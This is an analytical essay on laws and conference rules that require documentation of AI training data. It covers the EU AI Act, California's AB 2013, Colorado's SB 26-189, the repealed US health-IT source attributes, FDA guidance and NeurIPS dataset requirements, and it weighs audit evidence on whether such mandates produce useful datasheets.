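The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and recognising people's faces at a distance. Its rules for these uses apply from December 2027. The rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, which included many medical devices when the Act passed, apply from August 2028. Software used only for cybersecurity is mostly not high-risk, so the maker of a hospital's intrusion detector would probably have no duty to document its training data.

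Of the rules in the table, Article 10 comes closest to limiting which data a developer may use. It requires providers to consider where their data came from, how people labelled it, what they assume it measures, what gaps it has and whether it is biased. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose, and it must suit the setting where people will use the system. A company that trained a pneumonia detector on the emergency records from the earlier sections and sold it to walk-in clinics could therefore break the law even if it described the records perfectly.

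Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on sale, and Annex IV lists the contents. These include "datasheets" that describe the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and cleaned. The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to the authorities if they ask. For most of the listed uses, the provider judges its own compliance, so people outside the company might never read the datasheet. But if a medical device needs an outside assessment, the assessor examines the file before the device reaches patients.

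Hospitals and other users get instructions instead of the full file. The instructions must include the system's intended purpose and, where appropriate, relevant information about its training data. Users must follow them, but they apply only to the finished system and don't bind anyone else who downloads the dataset.

The creator of a free public dataset has no duty under these articles, and the Act only encourages people who share open components to write datasheets. But the duty on providers could improve public datasets indirectly. A company that built a product on the Kaggle stroke dataset could not complete the section on provenance, because nobody knows where the data came from. The company would have a strong reason to pay for better-documented data, which would give creators who want commercial users a reason to supply it. This is a promising way for a law to change how datasets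 are used, but because of the postponement, nobody can observe the effect before the end of 2027.

### Public summaries of training data

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must give detailed technical documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request and a shorter version to companies that build on their models. They must also publish a summary of each model's training content by the time the model goes on the EU market. Free and open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties but not from the summary.

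The Commission's template for the summary requires the names of the largest public datasets, a general description of the others, and a list of the web domains that supplied the most text or images. The provider also describes its licensed, user and synthetic data. The summary would help a publisher find out whether a company had copied its website. It would be much less useful to the hospital whose nurses' notes had been merged into a medical collection, because it might name only the collection. The summary also does not have to state which uses the data is unsuitable for.

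The duty began in August 2025 for new models, but providers of older ones have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will interpret the Act's phrase "sufficiently detailed".

California's AB 2013 applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, if the system has been released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The developer must post a high-level summary of the training datasets on its website. The law lists 12 kinds of information, including the sources or owners of the data, roughly how many data points there are, when they were collected, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted material.

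The law covers only systems that generate content such as text or images, although Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe it as a duty on all AI developers. It does not cover a model that estimates a patient's risk of stroke, for example. It also exempts systems whose only purpose is security and those built only for the federal government's military or national security work. It therefore excludes many of the high-stakes uses in the last two sections.

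There appears to be no public count of how many developers have complied. OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements, but these mostly describe broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed data. Someone choosing between two models would learn little from them. The law includes no penalty, but prosecutors could try to enforce it under California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

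Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without payment and forcing it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. When a law accepts more general public summaries, the complaint about trade secrets is weaker, but readers learn less.

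### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on AI used for decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care. It listed "dataset cards" as one example of the documents a developer could give to businesses using its system, and the public had no right to see them. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues overstate the requirement when they write that the law required developers to release Data Cards with high-risk models.

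That law never applied, because the legislature first delayed it to June 2026 and then, in May, replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have to tell the businesses that use their tools about the intended uses, the categories of training data and the known limitations. A lender could therefore learn that a credit model was trained on business loans and choose not to use it for mortgages. An applicant the lender turned down would not have the developer's documentation.

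The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a voluntary standard for documenting datasets and models. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the advocacy group wants the standard to cover whole systems too, because many risks come from how the parts interact. The group also wants the standard to distinguish between data used for initial training, later refinement and testing.

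### The rise and repeal of the US health rule

More than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors keep patient records in software certified under a programme of the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. From January 2025, developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to show users 31 "source attributes". According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule covered tools based on models that derive relationships from training or example data.

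The attributes were unusually close to what a clinical user needs. Besides the tool's funding, validation and maintenance, they covered who was included in and excluded from the training data, how representative the data was, and how relevant it was to the setting where staff would use the tool. They also included uses the developer cautioned against, though these cautions were only recommendations. The walk-in clinic's staff could have learned from these answers that a pneumonia tool was trained on emergency patients.

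In December 2025 the agency proposed ending the source-attribute requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The wider proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, but the final rule removed only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule still ended the source-attribute requirement. It also ended the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

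The agency announced the final rule on 26 October 2026. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December in *Department of Health and Human Services*, so developers must still comply for a few more weeks. The expected savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, so they do not show what the source attributes cost.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the agency's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. This is plausible, and it fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people read documentation closely only when something looks wrong. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee AI tools. If one committee reads the attributes before a purchase and rejects a bad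 tool, thousands of patients benefit, and the rate at which clinicians open the page does not measure that benefit.

There is a little evidence that hospitals used the information. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide to the rule, lists the source attributes as required on its checklist for new clinical AI tools. It also reports that the rule led several large academic medical centres to adopt model cards for tools they build themselves. Neither shows that a hospital rejected a tool because of this information. Hospitals can still demand the same information in purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small clinic has much less bargaining power than a large hospital group.

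### What the device regulator expects

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, including programs that analyse X-rays. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers describe how they collected their training and test data, who assigned the labels and how well the patients represent the intended users. It also suggested that a model card accompany the device. Guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that leaves out this information may struggle to get its product approved. The public usually sees only a short summary of the full submission that FDA staff review.

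Some decision-support software is exempt from FDA review if clinicians can independently check the reasons for its recommendations. FDA guidance, revised in January 2026, advises developers of such software to explain its logic and the data behind it. Nonalgorithmic argues that once the source attributes are removed, a federal rule against discrimination will be the only safeguard left for these tools. This slightly overstates the case, because a developer who explains nothing risks having the software treated as a medical device. But no agency routinely checks the explanations, and developers initially decide for themselves whether their software qualifies for the exemption.

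Newer kinds of medical device may get their own rules. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports on a telemedicine group's comments to the FDA on a discussion paper about generative AI. A discussion paper is an earlier step than guidance.

### What NeurIPS requires

The NeurIPS conference opened a track for papers about datasets in 2021. A researcher can miss out on a job or a grant because a paper was rejected, so the organisers have power over people who create data. Their rules have also been in place long enough for others to study their effects.

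The first call for papers required a link to the data, details of its licence, hosting and maintenance, and documentation in a form the authors could choose, such as a datasheet or a data statement. Later calls added requirements on file formats, long-term preservation and permanent identifiers. By 2025 authors also had to supply a Croissant file, which is a machine-readable description of the data.

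In 2026 the organisers made the responsible-AI fields of Croissant compulsory too. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, told authors that reviewers would see a flag on any submission without them. The full rules from NeurIPS go further and warn that missing answers may be grounds for rejection. Authors must describe:

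- limitations, including any uses they explicitly don't recommend
- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- what the data is meant to measure, and the uses for which they have and haven't shown that it does so
- possible social effects
- whether any of the data is synthetic
- source datasets, and how people or software collected, labelled and processed the data

These questions are better than those in most of the laws. A hospital submitting its pneumonia data would have to consider whether billing codes are a valid measure of pneumonia, and to name any uses it advises against. The answers are only advice, but they become public when the conference accepts the paper and the authors release the data.

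### What audits of the earlier rules found

In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) assessed documentation for 60 datasets from 2021 to 2023. They refined their scoring system during the first half of the study, so the main results come from the last 30 datasets, ten from each year. Two reviewers scored each dataset on 18 elements, with a minimum standard and a higher standard of excellence. Their scores were very similar after they discussed their disagreements.

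The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst met 39%. Every dataset passed on its purpose, its suitability and its description of what the data represents, all of which a paper needs anyway to persuade reviewers. None passed on stating its creators' perspective or measuring its environmental impact. NeurIPS did not clearly require either, so these failures reflect the researchers' high standards more than noncompliance with the conference's rules.

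Documentation did not improve as the rules became stricter.

| Median dataset, or share of datasets | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards met | 78% | 67% | 61% |
| Standards of excellence fully met | 29% | 25% | 13% |
| Included a datasheet, in the larger review by Wu and colleagues | 48% | 62% | 53% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that the share of datasets with structured documentation, such as a datasheet, fell from 80% to 50%. With ten datasets a year, that is a fall from eight to five, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues reviewed 238 papers in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (2024) and found no steady decline, as the last row shows. They counted only datasheets included with the paper, so the true shares may be higher. It is sounder to conclude that quality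 did not rise than that it fell.

The audits also do not prove that the rules had no effect. The track grew from 174 accepted papers in 2021 to 322 in 2023, and the new contributors may have been less interested in documentation than the earlier ones. Most of the added rules concerned formats and storage, so they would not lead anyone to write more about consent or bias.

Some authors did ignore an explicit rule, apparently because reviewers didn't check it. Licence details were compulsory from the start, but Wu and colleagues could not find a licence for 36 of the 238 papers (15%), even after checking the hosting sites. Only 40% of the papers discussed ethical concerns.

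*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) reports a more favourable comparison, between 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS and papers in journals that specialise in describing scientific data.

| Information in the paper | NeurIPS | Data journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 65% | 8% |
| Social concerns | 58% | 12% |
| Speech context, for language datasets | 72% | 17% |

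The gap is very large, but the conference's rules don't explain all of it. Machine-learning researchers had been arguing about biased data for years, and a paper on soil samples may not raise any social concerns. Still, the journals also publish papers written specifically to describe data, which suggests that researchers often leave these subjects out unless they are expected to cover them.

*Croissant Baker* (2026) found a Croissant file for 426 of the 497 papers accepted in 2025, including 28 of the 29 in health sciences. Of the 425 papers with a public link to a dataset, 423 had the file. Hosting platforms generate the basic file automatically, which probably explains the high compliance. Authors must write the responsible-AI fields themselves, and nobody appears to have published an audit of the 2026 answers yet.

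### What companies disclose without being forced

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the largest AI developers make public. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators covering its data, its models and how those models are used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

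Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers revised the indicators and added companies that had not taken part before. Whatever caused the fall, IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. This weakens the argument that disclosure is impossible, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers want to know what is in a model. The edition appeared just before California's law took effect and months before the Commission could issue fines, so it shows how companies behaved under little legal pressure. Later editions could show whether the laws made a difference.

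### Do mandates produce useful documents?

Supporters of mandates argue that documentation takes the writer time and mostly benefits strangers, so people write too little of it unless it is required. The evidence supports them on how much documentation gets written. Only about three in ten datasets on Hugging Face had a card with any content in 2023, when cards were voluntary, whereas nearly every dataset with a public link at NeurIPS 2025 had the required file. The low transparency scores also suggest that concern for reputation alone isn't enough to make most large developers describe their data.

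Opponents reply that people who write documentation only because they must will write as little as they can, and there is evidence for this too. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that even papers that documented informed consent tended to go no further than the ethics checklist required. The statements under California's law are general enough to fit many different models. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) makes the related criticism that conference rules still emphasise descriptions of a dataset over measurable standards of quality.

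Both arguments can be right because they concern different parts of a document. A mandate works well for facts that a program or a busy official can check, such as whether a licence is present, but poorly for judgements, such as whether emergency records suit a walk-in clinic, unless a knowledgeable person reads the answer and can reject it. Who reads the answers therefore matters as much as which questions are on the list. An assessor of medical devices has both the expertise and the power to refuse, so the EU's unpublished file may be more useful to patients than California's public page. However, outsiders found the mistakes in BookCorpus and CIC-IDS2017, and they couldn't have done so with a file that only a regulator sees.

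Bhardwaj and colleagues needed about an hour for each dataset, and they propose that NeurIPS appoint reviewers who look only at documentation. At that rate, one reading of each of the 987 submissions from 2023 would have taken almost 1,000 hours if all of them had contained a dataset. NeurIPS also found that its reviewers covered too few specialist fields. A reviewer who knows nothing about radiology, for example, is unlikely to question a claim about who labelled the X-rays.

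The 2026 rule allows a better test of mandates. Specialists could compare datasets from 2025, before the responsible-AI fields were compulsory, with datasets from 2026, judging whether the documentation for each names a specific unsuitable use and gives a correct reason. If half the datasets met that standard in 2025, 167 from each year would be enough to detect a rise to 65%, by the formula used earlier for the trial of datasheets. The specialists should read the papers as well as the Croissant files, because otherwise a warning moved from the paper to the Croissant file would count as an improvement.
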